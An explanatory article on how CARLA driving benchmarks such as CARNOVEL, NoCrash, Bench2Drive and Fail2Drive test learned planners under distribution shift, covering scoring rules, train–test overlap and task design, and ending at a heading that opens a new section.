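# Distribution-shift benchmarks for self-driving in the CARLA simulator

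## Learned planners, CARLA and distribution shift

In self-driving research, a planner chooses the vehicle's future path and speed. Many planners learn to do this by copying recorded driving, and researchers usually test them on roads and events much like those in the recordings. A distribution-shift benchmark puts the planner in scenes missing from its training data, such as a roundabout when the recordings held only ordinary junctions, and measures whether the car still reaches its destination or at least avoids harm. Two such benchmarks, CARNOVEL (2020) and Fail2Drive (2026), run in CARLA, an open-source simulator that is now the usual choice for this work.

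### What a planner does and how it learns

At each step, the planner receives an observation x, which may be a camera image, a LiDAR scan (distances measured with laser pulses), the car's speed, or a mix of these. It also receives a rough route instruction, either a goal position or a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". It outputs a plan y, a short sequence of positions for the car to occupy.

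Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduced CARNOVEL in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* In their set-up, a separate low-level controller works out the steering, throttle and brake that move the car from one planned position to the next. They also assume that the car's own position is known exactly, so a bad satellite fix cannot explain a failure in their tests. Some older planners output a steering angle directly. According to Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, planners that drive from camera images now generally output lists of positions.

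Nobody writes the rule from x to y by hand. Imitation learning fits it to expert demonstrations: pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of what the sensors registered and what a competent driver then did. The planner is a neural network with adjustable numbers θ, and it assigns a probability q(y | x; θ) to every possible plan. Training looks for the θ under which the expert's actual plans come out most probable:

θ̂ = arg max over θ of Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

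Other versions produce a single prediction and are trained to reduce its distance from what the expert did. This simple form of imitation, learned from a fixed set of recordings, is also called behaviour cloning. The training objective has no terms for collisions, lanes or destinations, so the planner learns to brake for pedestrians only if the recordings show the expert doing so often enough.

### The simulator

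Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built the CARLA simulator on Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine. A server program renders the world and moves everything in it. The planner runs in a client program, which receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The first release had two towns. Town 1 (later written Town01), with 2.9 km of drivable road, was for training, and Town 2, with 1.4 km, was for testing. Later releases added larger and more varied maps, including Town 13, which covers 100 km² and has residential, industrial and rural districts. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) sets its routes in Town 13.

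The simulated car can carry cameras, LiDAR and radar. CARLA also provides information that no real car could measure, such as the exact position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian. A planner that uses this information in place of camera or LiDAR data is called a privileged planner. Privileged planners help diagnose failures, because if one drives into an obstacle whose exact position it was given, poor perception was not the cause.

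The other cars run on CARLA's autopilot, which Huang (2021), in *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation*, describes as a set of hard-coded rules with privileged access to true distances, traffic-light states and other vehicles' routes. The same autopilot often serves as the expert that learned planners imitate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their first imitation planner on about 14 hours of human driving, but a program is cheaper than human drivers and can drive competently for as long as needed. The CARNOVEL demonstrations come from the autopilot. The simulated pedestrians are cruder. They can follow simple paths, but Huang notes that they "will not exhibit any interest in self-preservation".

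Testing on real roads is expensive. Even a single robotic car takes significant funds and staff, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, and one car would meet very few of the rare events that matter. Nobody could responsibly stage some of those events, such as a child running into the road. A simulator also makes drives repeatable. With the same random seed, vehicles and pedestrians appear and behave in the same way, so two planners can face the same traffic.

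Simulation is less realistic than real-world driving, and Gerstenecker and colleagues state that they do not claim their results transfer directly to deployment. They defend simulation as a controlled setting for comparing planners, a more modest claim that is easier to support.

### Two sources of shift

Write p_train(x) for the distribution of observations in the expert demonstrations and p_test(x) for the distribution that the planner meets when someone tests it. Distribution shift means that

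p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x)

Training keeps the planner's error low on average over p_train, but not necessarily elsewhere. Where p_train(x) is close to zero, the demonstrations barely constrain the network's output. The output may still be sensible there, but it was not checked during training.

The two distributions can differ because the planner is driving somewhere unlike the places in its training recordings. For example, a planner trained on right-angled junctions may reach a roundabout when its recordings contain nothing similar. This kind of shift does not depend on how well the planner drives, because the observations would still be new if the expert were driving there.

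A planner's inputs can also differ from the recorded ones because it drives a little differently from the expert, even on the streets where the expert made the recordings. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that ordinary statistical learning assumes one prediction has no effect on the next input. But a planner's output moves the car, and the car's position determines the next observation. A car that holds a heading one degree off the direction of its lane will be about 0.87 metres to one side after 50 metres. If the expert always kept to the middle, the recordings contain no view from there and no example of how to get back, so the next error is more likely than the first was.

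Errors can accumulate much faster when a planner can't recover from them. Suppose a drive takes 100 decisions, and in situations familiar from the demonstrations the planner gets one decision in a thousand wrong. If it recovers at once from every error, the expected number of wrong decisions is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If instead the first error carries the car into unfamiliar territory and every later decision is wrong, decision number t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected total is about 4.9, nearly fifty times as many. For a drive of 200 decisions, the expected totals are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length doubles the first total and almost quadruples the second.

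This compounding error adds at most εH² to the expert's cost over a drive of H decisions, where ε is the planner's error rate in the expert's own situations. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the added cost does grow with the square of H. The bound is much better if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong decision can add to the cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. A planner with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself then adds at most uεH, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

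Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to get a low error rate in those situations. The partly trained planner drives, the expert labels each situation it encounters with the right action, and the planner trains again on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert on demand. Some teams instead inject noise into the controls while recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. The CARNOVEL demonstrations contain no recoveries.

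*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic dependence on H, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same rule at every step, behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective above needs a number of demonstrations that grows only linearly with H.

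A driving planner uses the same network at every step, so it looks closer to their case. But they also assume that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly, which is doubtful when the expert reads the simulator's hidden state and the planner has only a camera. Even if that assumption holds, the milder result covers only the planner's own errors in an unchanged world, so it guarantees nothing about the roundabout.

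### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds the planner a recording of an expert's drive and compares its output at each moment with what the expert did. The planner's next observation is always the one the expert saw, even if its output was wrong. A closed-loop test can reveal compounding error, which an open-loop test can't, because the planner's output moves the car and its mistakes affect what it observes next.

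In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of planners in CARLA, measured each one's prediction error on recordings, and then let each one drive. Prediction error was only weakly related to driving performance, and planners with identical error could differ dramatically on the road. Part of the reason is that average error doesn't show whether errors cancel out or accumulate over time. A planner whose heading alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right stays close to the correct line, while a planner that is always one degree too far left leaves the lane, even though the average size of their errors on a recording is the same.

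Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison seven years later on 36 harder routes, averaging 1.5 km, and found an even worse correlation. They also point out that a plan to merge left and a plan to merge right can be equally far from the expert's path, and so have the same distance-based error, even when one of the lanes has a car in it. Weighting each error by the planner's own uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%, but not by enough to make an open-loop score a substitute for driving.

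### Scoring a drive

A closed-loop benchmark in CARLA consists of tasks. Each task specifies a map, a start, a destination and the traffic conditions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from one initial state of the simulator. These benchmarks commonly use three scores.

Success rate = successful episodes ÷ all episodes

Infractions per kilometre = collisions and traffic violations ÷ kilometres driven

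Driving score = (1/N) Σᵢ RᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of routes, Rᵢ the percentage of route i that the car completed, and Pᵢ a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for its infractions

Benchmarks define success differently, so their success rates are hard to compare. In the original CARLA tests, a car succeeded if it reached the goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. The software logged collisions but let the episode continue. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) considered this too lenient and said it made infraction counts ambiguous, since a crash after leaving the road might count as one infraction or two. Their NoCrash benchmark ends the episode as a failure at any collision above a set force. CARNOVEL is stricter still, requiring the car to reach its destination without any infraction.

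The penalty factor, P, has also changed between versions of the Leaderboard, CARLA's public competition. Under *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed factor. Under *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each infraction instead adds a coefficient c to a running sum, and P = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum).

| Infraction | Version 1.0: multiply P by | Version 2.1: add to the sum |
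|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

In a hypothetical drive on a 2 km route, the car runs a red light and later scrapes another vehicle. After 1.6 km it stops and does not move again, so the simulator ends the episode.

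- Success rate: 0 out of 1, or 0%, under all three definitions, because the car never arrived.
- Infractions per kilometre: 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25.
- Driving score, version 1.0: R = 80 and P = 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so the score is 33.6.
- Driving score, version 2.1: P = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 0.476, so the score is 38.1.

If the car had gone on to the destination without further infractions, it would have had 1.0 infractions per kilometre and a driving score of 42.0 or 47.6. The original CARLA rule would count the drive as a success, provided it took no more than 12 minutes, but CARNOVEL's rule would still count it as a failure.

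Suppose the car in this example could have finished the route only by having one more collision with a vehicle. Under the old multiplicative formula, finishing would have lowered its score from 33.6 to 25.2, so it did better by stopping. Competitors noticed this, and some began to look for the best moment to stop. The CARLA Leaderboard organisers gave this as their reason for introducing the new formula in March 2025, and they advise against comparing its scores with those from the previous version. The new formula reduces the incentive to stop but doesn't remove it. In this invented case, the car would score 35.7 for finishing with the extra collision and 38.1 for stopping.

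## New routes, new towns and new kinds of scene

A success rate or driving score measures how well a planner did on one set of tasks. Whether it also measures generalization depends on how those tasks differ from the training recordings. Researchers use "generalization" for at least three different tests.

In a new-route test, the planner drives between starts and destinations not used in the recordings, on a map where the expert drove, so the recordings may still cover every street along the way. In a new-town test, the map is also new, with different buildings and a different street plan, but its parts are familiar: ordinary lanes and junctions, traffic lights, and cars that follow the autopilot's rules. In a new-scene test, the planner faces a kind of situation that the recordings do not contain on any map, such as a roundabout or a fully blocked road. This can happen on a street that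 the recordings cover well.

Most CARLA benchmarks test driving models on new routes or in new towns. The table compares five of them, including AnyWeather, from *Learning Situational Driving* (Ohn-Bar, Prakash et al., 2020), and the benchmark from *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024).

| Benchmark | New in the test | Shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA benchmark (2017) | Town 2, two weathers | Lane following, right-angled turns, kinds of road user |
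| NoCrash (2019) | Town 2, two weathers, heavier traffic | The same |
| AnyWeather (2020) | Town 2, ten weathers | The same |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | Routes; a separate validation map, Town 13 | A published list of scenario types |
| Bench2Drive (2024) | Exact places and their combination with weather | Towns, weathers and all 44 scenario types |

### From Town 1 to Town 2

Dosovitskiy and colleagues set four tasks in the original benchmark: driving straight to a destination, making one turn, navigating anywhere in town on empty streets, and navigating among other cars and pedestrians. The planner could ignore traffic lights and speed limits. Training used Town 1 in four weather conditions, and two others were reserved for testing.

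On the empty-street navigation task, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' imitation planner reached 86% of its destinations in Town 1. These routes were already new to the planner, because their starts and destinations differed from those in the recordings. New weather lowered the success rate only slightly, to 84%. In Town 2, the success rate fell to 40%, even though the routes were less than half as long, averaging 360 m against 770 m. A system that combined learned image recognition with hand-written driving rules fell further, from 80% to 24%, so the problem was not specific to imitation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the difference between the effects of new weather and a new town to the training data, which included several weathers but only one town.

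The planner scored 44% in a new town with new weather, slightly better than in the new town alone, but the difference is probably noise. According to *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2019), the benchmark has 25 episodes per weather, which makes 100 episodes for Town 2 in familiar weather and 50 in new weather. At success rates around 40%, the standard error is about 5 points over 100 episodes and 7 points over 50.

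Within two years, planners had nearly solved these tasks. For the two navigation tasks in Town 2, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists success rates of 38–44% for the 2017 planner and 99–100% for one published in 2019. Selection may explain some of the gain. Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five training seeds on this benchmark, and Ohn-Bar and colleagues the best of five test runs. Town 2 was also public, so anyone could keep the design that happened to score well there. But picking the best of five would not raise a success rate from 40% to 99%, so most of the gain must be real.

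### NoCrash and AnyWeather

Codevilla and colleagues built NoCrash because they thought the 2017 tasks mostly tested lane keeping and right-angled turns. NoCrash has 25 pairs of start and destination points in each town, and the planner drives between each pair on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The benchmark splits towns and weathers the same way as the original. Running a red light, unlike a collision, does not end the episode.

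Their own planner, CILRS, receives one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. It learned from 10 hours of driving by a rule-based expert in Town 1. These were its success rates, averaged over three runs:

| CILRS success rate (%) | Empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, training weather | 97 | 83 | 42 |
| Town 1, new weather | 96 | 77 | 47 |
| Town 2, training weather | 66 | 49 | 23 |
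| Town 2, new weather | 90 | 56 | 24 |

CILRS matched or beat the three earlier planners in the comparison in all twelve of these conditions. It lost 55 points with dense traffic in the training town, compared with 31 points on moving to an empty Town 2.

Oddly, the planner scored 90% in an empty Town 2 in new weather but only 66% in familiar weather. When Ohn-Bar and colleagues ran the published model again, they got 71% in new weather and 65% in familiar weather, so most of the difference disappeared. Codevilla and colleagues trained the planner twelve times with different random seeds and report that its success rate on tasks with traffic could change by up to 42%. Small differences between planners on NoCrash are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

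AnyWeather runs the 2017 tasks in Town 2 under all ten weathers absent from training, including heavy rain at sunset. On navigation in traffic, Ohn-Bar and colleagues' planner reached 98% with the original two test weathers but 78.4% with all ten.

The failures were probably not spread evenly across the ten weathers. An earlier stage of the planner averaged 77.2% on this task, and Ohn-Bar and colleagues report that several weathers had a success rate of zero. With that average, at most two of the ten can have scored zero on this task, and if two did, the other eight averaged 96.5%. The 2017 finding that new weather is easier than a new town therefore depended on which weathers the benchmark held back from training.

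### The Leaderboard and Bench2Drive

The CARLA Challenge, a public competition, began in 2019 and was later hosted on the CARLA Leaderboard. Both test planners on scripted events along fixed routes. The Leaderboard's organisers draw the events from a typology by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, and publish the full list, which includes merging, yielding to emergency vehicles and negotiating roundabouts. Competitors can therefore collect demonstrations of every type of event before they submit a planner, even if they have never seen the test routes. For example, they have good reason to record roundabouts, which are novel in CARNOVEL because its recordings contain none.

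Version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard has 39 scenario types on routes of 7 to 10 km. Jia and colleagues noted in 2024 that entrants were scoring below 10 out of 100, too low to separate good planners from bad ones. Scores are also erratic because penalties multiply along a long route. In their example, three drives that each cover 90% of the route, with zero, one and two red-light violations, score 90, 63 and 44.1 respectively.

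Bench2Drive replaces the long drive with 220 test routes of about 150 m. Jia and colleagues added five scenario types to the Leaderboard's 39 and made five routes for each of the 44. Each route contains one scenario, so a failure points to a particular skill. The team also released official training clips so that researchers can compare learning methods on equal data. The clips cover the same 44 types in 12 towns and 23 weathers, and a standard subset of 1,000 clips has about 23 solved examples per type.

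Bench2Drive therefore tests planners on new routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) makes the same criticism, arguing that planners see test environments such as Town 12 during training, so the benchmark is closer to a "training" benchmark than to a test on unseen towns.

Scores have risen steeply. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list a driving score of 45.81 and a success rate of 16.36% for UniAD, one of the planners in the original Bench2Drive study. Among planners trained on the official clips, SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score in their October 2026 comparison, 89.15, with a success rate of 70.00%. AlignDrive scores 89.07 and succeeds on more routes (73.18%). TFv6, which was trained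 on other demonstrations, has the highest results overall, with a driving score of 94.70 and a success rate of 82.1%.

TFv6's demonstrations come from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. The official clips come from Think2Drive, an expert trained by trial and error, which drives less consistently. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran each expert three times through the same hard-braking scenario, PDM-Lite's speeds were identical in every run, while Think2Drive's varied with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. PDM-Lite's driving score on the benchmark is about 97, so TFv6 has little left to gain by copying it more closely, although TFv6 still fails on roughly 39 of the 220 routes.

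Driving scores from different papers should be compared with care. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two scoring protocols. CARLA's multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for each minimum-speed infraction, while Bench2Drive's counts slow driving only in a separate efficiency measure, so a slow planner gets a higher driving score under Bench2Drive's. The test software can also give a planner an unfamiliar input that has nothing to do with the road. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the default controller can replace the planner's own steering with an angle toward the next target point on the route, and that point can lie far outside anything in the planner's training data.

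The unaltered routes in Fail2Drive use standard CARLA scenarios at other places, in Town 13, so they offer a rough check on whether Bench2Drive scores hold elsewhere. Gerstenecker and colleagues list a Bench2Drive driving score of 86.8 for the planner HiP-AD and measured 74.1 on these routes. Another planner, TransFuser++, has 84.2 on Bench2Drive and scored 83.3. The routes are longer and the selection of scenarios differs, so HiP-AD's 12.7-point drop can't be attributed to location alone. Still, HiP-AD has the higher score on Bench2Drive but did clearly worse than TransFuser++ on these routes, even though the kinds of event were familiar.

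### The argument from overlap

Gerstenecker and colleagues object that benchmarks of this sort reuse training scenarios at test time, so success can reflect memorization. The argument is stronger when its steps are explicit:

1. The training data contain solved examples of every scenario type in the test, with the same object models and the same scripts.
2. A planner could handle these scenarios with a general rule, such as leaving the lane when something blocks it, or with a narrow rule, such as changing lanes at a construction sign.
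3. In the test, the sign and the blockage appear together, as they did in training. Both rules produce the same driving and earn the same score.
4. Coping with a new kind of scene requires the general rule.
5. A high score is therefore no evidence that the planner will cope with a new kind of scene.

The conclusion leaves open that a high-scoring planner did learn the general rule. In terms of odds,

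P(general | score) ÷ P(narrow | score) = [P(general) ÷ P(narrow)] × [P(score | general) ÷ P(score | narrow)]

If a high score is equally likely under both rules, the last factor is 1, and someone who thought the narrow rule more probable before the test should still think so afterwards.

Bench2Drive satisfies step 1 by design. Step 2 is plausible only if planners learn narrow rules, and NoCrash supplied evidence that they do. Codevilla and colleagues found that CILRS reacted better to cars whose model and colour were more common in the recordings. They also describe an "inertia problem". When the expert's car is stationary, perhaps at a red light, the recordings nearly always show it still stationary a moment later. A planner can learn from this to stay put because its speed is zero, whatever colour the light is, and then it may never set off again. Fail2Drive adds construction sites without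 their usual warning sign, and some planners no longer changed lanes there.

A natural objection to step 3 is that new towns, weathers and traffic are real shifts, and they can separate cues that always went together in training. The inertia problem is an example. After training on 100 hours of data, CILRS ran out of time in about 2% of episodes on the empty streets of Town 1. In Town 2 with new weather, it ran out of time in 42% of episodes and succeeded in 55%, compared with 91% for the version trained on 10 hours. Testing only in familiar conditions would have missed most of this. The planner that was trained in Town 1 and scored 99–100% in Town 2 must also have learned something about lanes and turns that did not depend on Town 1's buildings.

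So the argument does not cover every kind of robustness. A high score in a new town is evidence of robustness to new towns, within the range the test covers. It is much weaker evidence of robustness to new scenes, because moving a standard construction site to another street leaves the sign next to the blockage. The argument also gives little support to Bench2Drive scores, because the benchmark's towns and weathers all appear in the training clips. To find out whether a planner responds to the sign or to the blockage, a test has to remove one and keep the other. *BLUE* (2026), for example, reports results on such a test, Fail2Drive, alongside Bench2Drive as a separate measure of generalization.

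### Is denser traffic a new kind of scene?

NoCrash's dense traffic consists only of cars and pedestrians, both of which were common in the training data. Codevilla and colleagues recorded their demonstrations with 30 to 70 vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians on Town 1's 2.9 km of road. According to Ohn-Bar and colleagues, the dense condition in Town 2 puts 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians on 1.4 km. That is 50 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 10 to 24 in training, and 107 pedestrians per kilometre, compared with 17 to 34.

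A planner in dense traffic will often face arrangements of road users that the recordings never showed, but the task is also harder in itself, so the low scores may not be due to novelty alone. Ohn-Bar and colleagues ran the rule-based expert, for which no scene is new, on the same tasks, and it succeeded in only 41% of dense episodes in Town 2. It failed because other cars and pedestrians ran into it or blocked a junction indefinitely.

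| Town 2, training weather | Empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's success rate (%) | 96 | 91 | 41 |
| CILRS's success rate, second evaluation (%) | 65 | 46 | 20 |
| CILRS as a share of the expert | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As a fraction of the expert's success rate, CILRS's success rate fell when traffic was introduced but barely fell further when regular traffic became dense. This ratio is crude because the two drivers may fail in different episodes, but it suggests that much of the drop from 46% to 20% came from difficulty that had nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

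The correct behaviour also stays mostly the same. The NoCrash expert slows for a pedestrian between 5 and 15 metres away, stops for a closer one, and stops when the vehicle ahead is within 5 metres. Denser traffic triggers these responses more often. But the expert never overtakes or changes lanes, so the recordings contain no examples of getting out of a jam by driving around a stationary car.

This suggests classing a scene as a new kind if it requires a response that the recordings never show for that cause. A pig crossing the road qualifies even though the response is ordinary braking, because no recording shows a driver braking for a pig. A jam that the car has to drive around also qualifies, but an ordinary queue of any length does not. CARNOVEL counts busy towns among its novel tasks, alongside roundabouts and hills. By this criterion, busy towns belong there only to the extent that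 their traffic requires something the autopilot did not demonstrate.

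## How a suite of novel driving tasks is built

A benchmark for distribution shift has to specify both the planner's training data and its test conditions. CARNOVEL provides demonstrations from one CARLA town for training, and 27 driving tasks for testing, with roads or traffic unlike those in the demonstrations.

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL because the training and test scenarios in the CARLA Challenge overlapped. Two planners trained in Town01 had solved the challenge in Town02 with almost 100% success, but both failed on most of CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

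### One training town

All the demonstrations come from the small Town01. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trains a different kind of planner there, describes the town as about 410 by 344 metres, with T junctions and intersections. Filos and colleagues recorded the autopilot there without actuator noise, so the car stayed close to its intended line.

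A failure in an unusual bend can come from the unfamiliar road or from the planner drifting off the autopilot's path. Training on demonstrations that include recoveries from such drift might raise a planner's CARNOVEL score even if they contained no new roads.

The tasks are out of distribution only for a planner trained on Town01 or something similar. For a planner trained on Bench2Drive's clips, which cover 12 towns, a CARNOVEL task may be just a new route. Its score would then be hard to compare with those in the original study, even on identical tasks.

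Researchers can choose which sensors a planner uses on CARNOVEL. Some of the planners that Filos and colleagues tested use LiDAR, another uses a forward-facing camera, and one is a privileged planner. In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) later ran a planner on the same tasks using a camera image, the car's speed and a list of points along the route. Two planners' CARNOVEL scores can therefore differ because of their inputs as well as their learning methods.

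### The four families

The 27 tasks fall into four families. Each task consists of a start and a destination chosen by Filos and colleagues. The planner attempts each task ten times, for a total of 270 episodes. The last column of the table is inferred from the shape of the roads, because the paper doesn't specify which learned habit each family challenges.

| Family | Tasks | Episodes | What the Town01 demonstrations lack | Habit it challenges |
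|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbnormalTurns | 7 | 70 | Turns that are not right-angled | Steering through a quarter-turn |
| BusyTown | 11 | 110 | Probably traffic this heavy | Expecting the lane ahead to clear |
| Hills | 4 | 40 | Slopes | Treating the road as flat |
| Roundabouts | 5 | 50 | Circular junctions | Steering toward the exit at once |

In Town01, "turn left" nearly always means a heading change of about 90 degrees. If a planner that has learned this turn makes it at a side road that leaves at 60 degrees, it ends up pointing 30 degrees away from its lane, and after another ten metres it is five metres to one side. A planner can avoid this by using its observations of the road, or the goal position if it receives one. AbnormalTurns tests whether it uses either when the turn it has learned is wrong for the road.

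Roundabouts conflict more directly with the driving in the demonstrations. CARLA's traffic keeps to the right, so a car taking the exit on its left must first steer right and then drive about three quarters of the way round the circle. Every left turn in the demonstrations began with steering left. Filos and colleagues assume that a navigation system can give commands such as "take the second exit", but Town01 has no roundabout where a planner could have learned to follow them.

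Slopes interfere with sensing and control. If the road starts to rise at a 10% grade ten metres ahead of the car, the surface twenty metres ahead is one metre higher than the ground under the wheels. On a flat map, laser returns from that height come from obstacles such as other cars, so a LiDAR planner may brake for the hill. The same grade slows the car by nearly 1 m/s every second unless the throttle compensates. A planner that outputs positions relies on the low-level controller to do this. In the sample code that Filos and colleagues published with the paper, a plan is eight points with two coordinates each, so it does not include height.

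BusyTown fits the idea of a novel scene least well. Filos and colleagues give roundabouts, turns that are not right-angled and hills as examples of what the training data lack, and they report the BusyTown results only in an appendix. The doubt about NoCrash's dense traffic applies here too. Yet BusyTown is the largest family, with 41% of all episodes, so an average over all 270 gives the most weight to the family whose novelty is most doubtful. This is a good reason to report the four scores separately.

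The tasks also change more than the feature they are named after. Town01 has no roundabouts, so a roundabout task has to run in another town, where the buildings, road markings and lane layout may also be new. The planners' near-perfect scores in Town02 are limited evidence that a change of town has little effect on them, because Town02 has the same sort of streets and junctions as Town01. A better control would be an ordinary crossing in the same town as the roundabout, but CARNOVEL has no such matched tasks. If a planner passed the crossing and failed the roundabout, the roundabout's shape would be the likely cause.

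### One episode, step by step

Filos and colleagues released their code as OATomobile, a Python library that runs on CARLA 0.9.6. It wraps the simulator in the OpenAI Gym interface, a common convention for sending actions to an environment and receiving observations back.

1. The experimenter selects a task. The Filos and colleagues project page shows two of them under the names AbnormalTurns0-v0 and Roundabouts2-v0, so each task has a family, a number and a version.

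2. CARLA loads the map. According to CARLA's *Maps and navigation*, a map consists of a 3D model of the town and a road definition in OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for roads, lanes and junctions. The sensors register the 3D model, while navigation software works from the road definition.

3. The `reset` function starts the episode and returns the first observation. The start and destination stay the same in all ten attempts. What changes is the rest of the simulator's initial state, chiefly the other road users.

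4. A navigation system supplies the route. CARLA (2019) describes one in its notes on version 0.9.5. It works out a path from an origin to a target and returns a list of points along the road, each with a command such as TURN_LEFT.

5. The planner turns the observation and the goal into a plan. In the published sample code, it starts from eight random positions and adjusts them in 20 small steps toward a plan that its models rate as likely for the expert and that ends near the goal.

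6. The `step` function passes the low-level controller's commands to the simulator, which moves the car and returns a new observation, a reward, some extra information and a flag for whether the episode is over.

7. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the flag is set. The attempt succeeds if the car has reached the destination without any infraction.

The text of the paper does not name the towns in which the 27 tasks run, though an appendix shows the tasks as pictures. Town03 is a plausible setting for the roundabouts because CARLA's *Town 3* describes a central roundabout there. If all five Roundabouts tasks run in Town03, some or all of them may be different routes through the same roundabout, and a planner that fails all five may be failing for a single reason.

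The repetitions raise a similar question. Ten attempts at one task are not ten separate tests of roundabout driving, because the road is the same each time. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. If the five tasks are a sample from a larger set of roundabouts, the 50 episodes are worth about as much as

n = 50 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, that is 50. With ρ = 0.5 it is about 9, and with ρ = 1 it is 5, one for each task. The true value is probably high for some planners. One of the planners in the original study succeeded in 20% of Roundabouts episodes with a reported error of zero. The simplest explanation is that it completed one of the five tasks every time and the other four never.

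Repeating the benchmark today means running old software. According to the *OATomobile* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the code was last changed in July 2023 and has 14 open issues. The library's instructions specify CARLA 0.9.6 and mention tests on Python 3.5. Moving the tasks to a newer simulator would also change the benchmark, since Francis and colleagues warn that version 0.9.6 changed the rendering and the pedestrians' behaviour so much that its results can't be compared with those from earlier versions.

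The definition of success can also change between papers. Francis and colleagues describe success on CARNOVEL as reaching the destination, omitting the requirement that the car commit no infractions, and they report collisions and lane invasions separately. If they applied that definition as written, their planner had to meet an easier criterion than the planners they compared it with, whose scores are almost exactly those in the 2020 paper.

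### What a program can draw at random

Making test scenes by program is usually called "procedural generation", but the term can refer to very different amounts of novelty. CARNOVEL does not generate roads. Filos and colleagues chose its routes by hand and randomized only the initial state.

A complete driving episode has a map m, a route r on that map, scenario parameters c (such as the weather, the number of cars or the position of an obstacle) and an initial state s. A program that generates episodes draws them from a distribution, which splits into four factors:

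p(m, r, c, s) = p(m) · p(r | m) · p(c | m, r) · p(s | m, r, c)

A benchmark designer can set any of these by hand and let the program choose the others at random. Each factor limits the ones to its right. For example, a random route in Town01 can't include a roundabout, because the map has none.

The program varies the starting positions of the other cars and pedestrians, as in CARNOVEL. This shows whether a success depended on lucky timing, but it adds no new roads or kinds of event.

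**Route.** In the *Generative Planning* experiments, the program picks a random goal in Town01 and a random starting point at least 10 metres from any other road user. This produces many different drives past the same junctions. The Robotics Club's *Coding week19 10/07-10/13*, a student project blog, describes a more systematic version for Town02, in which a program reads the town's OpenDRIVE file and writes test cases with a start, an end, a length and the sequence of left, right and straight commands.

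Such a program could also search for unusual roads by computing the change of heading at every junction on a map and keeping the turns that are far from 90 degrees. This would produce a family much like AbnormalTurns, with an explicit rule for what belongs in it and every qualifying turn included.

**Scenario parameters.** The road and perhaps the route stay fixed while the program samples what happens on them. In Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, the user specifies ranges and conditions, such as a parked car somewhere along the kerb at a slight angle, and the software generates concrete scenes that meet them.

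Many suites list their scenario parameters instead of sampling them. OpenDILab's *Carla Benchmark Evaluation* describes suites that each consist of a town, several kinds of weather, a number of vehicles and pedestrians, and a text file of starting and target points. In the suite name FullTown01-v2, "FullTown01" means unrestricted routes in Town 1, and "v2" specifies the weather and traffic. A fixed list makes a test easy to repeat exactly, but it tests the planner only on the listed combinations.

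**The road itself.** A program that draws maps can produce junctions that no designer has drawn and no planner has trained on. Only this level has an endless supply of new road shapes.

Most published work stays at the lower levels. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers planners that learn by trial and error in CARLA, finds that researchers create most scenarios manually and study roundabouts and multilane highways less often than simpler layouts.

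Hand-defined tasks were still in use in 2026. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains on six predefined tasks in each of Town05 and Town06 and tests on six in each of Town03 and Town04. During training, a program picks a town and then one of its six tasks at random. This affects how often the planner practises each task but creates no new tasks.

### How a program makes a road

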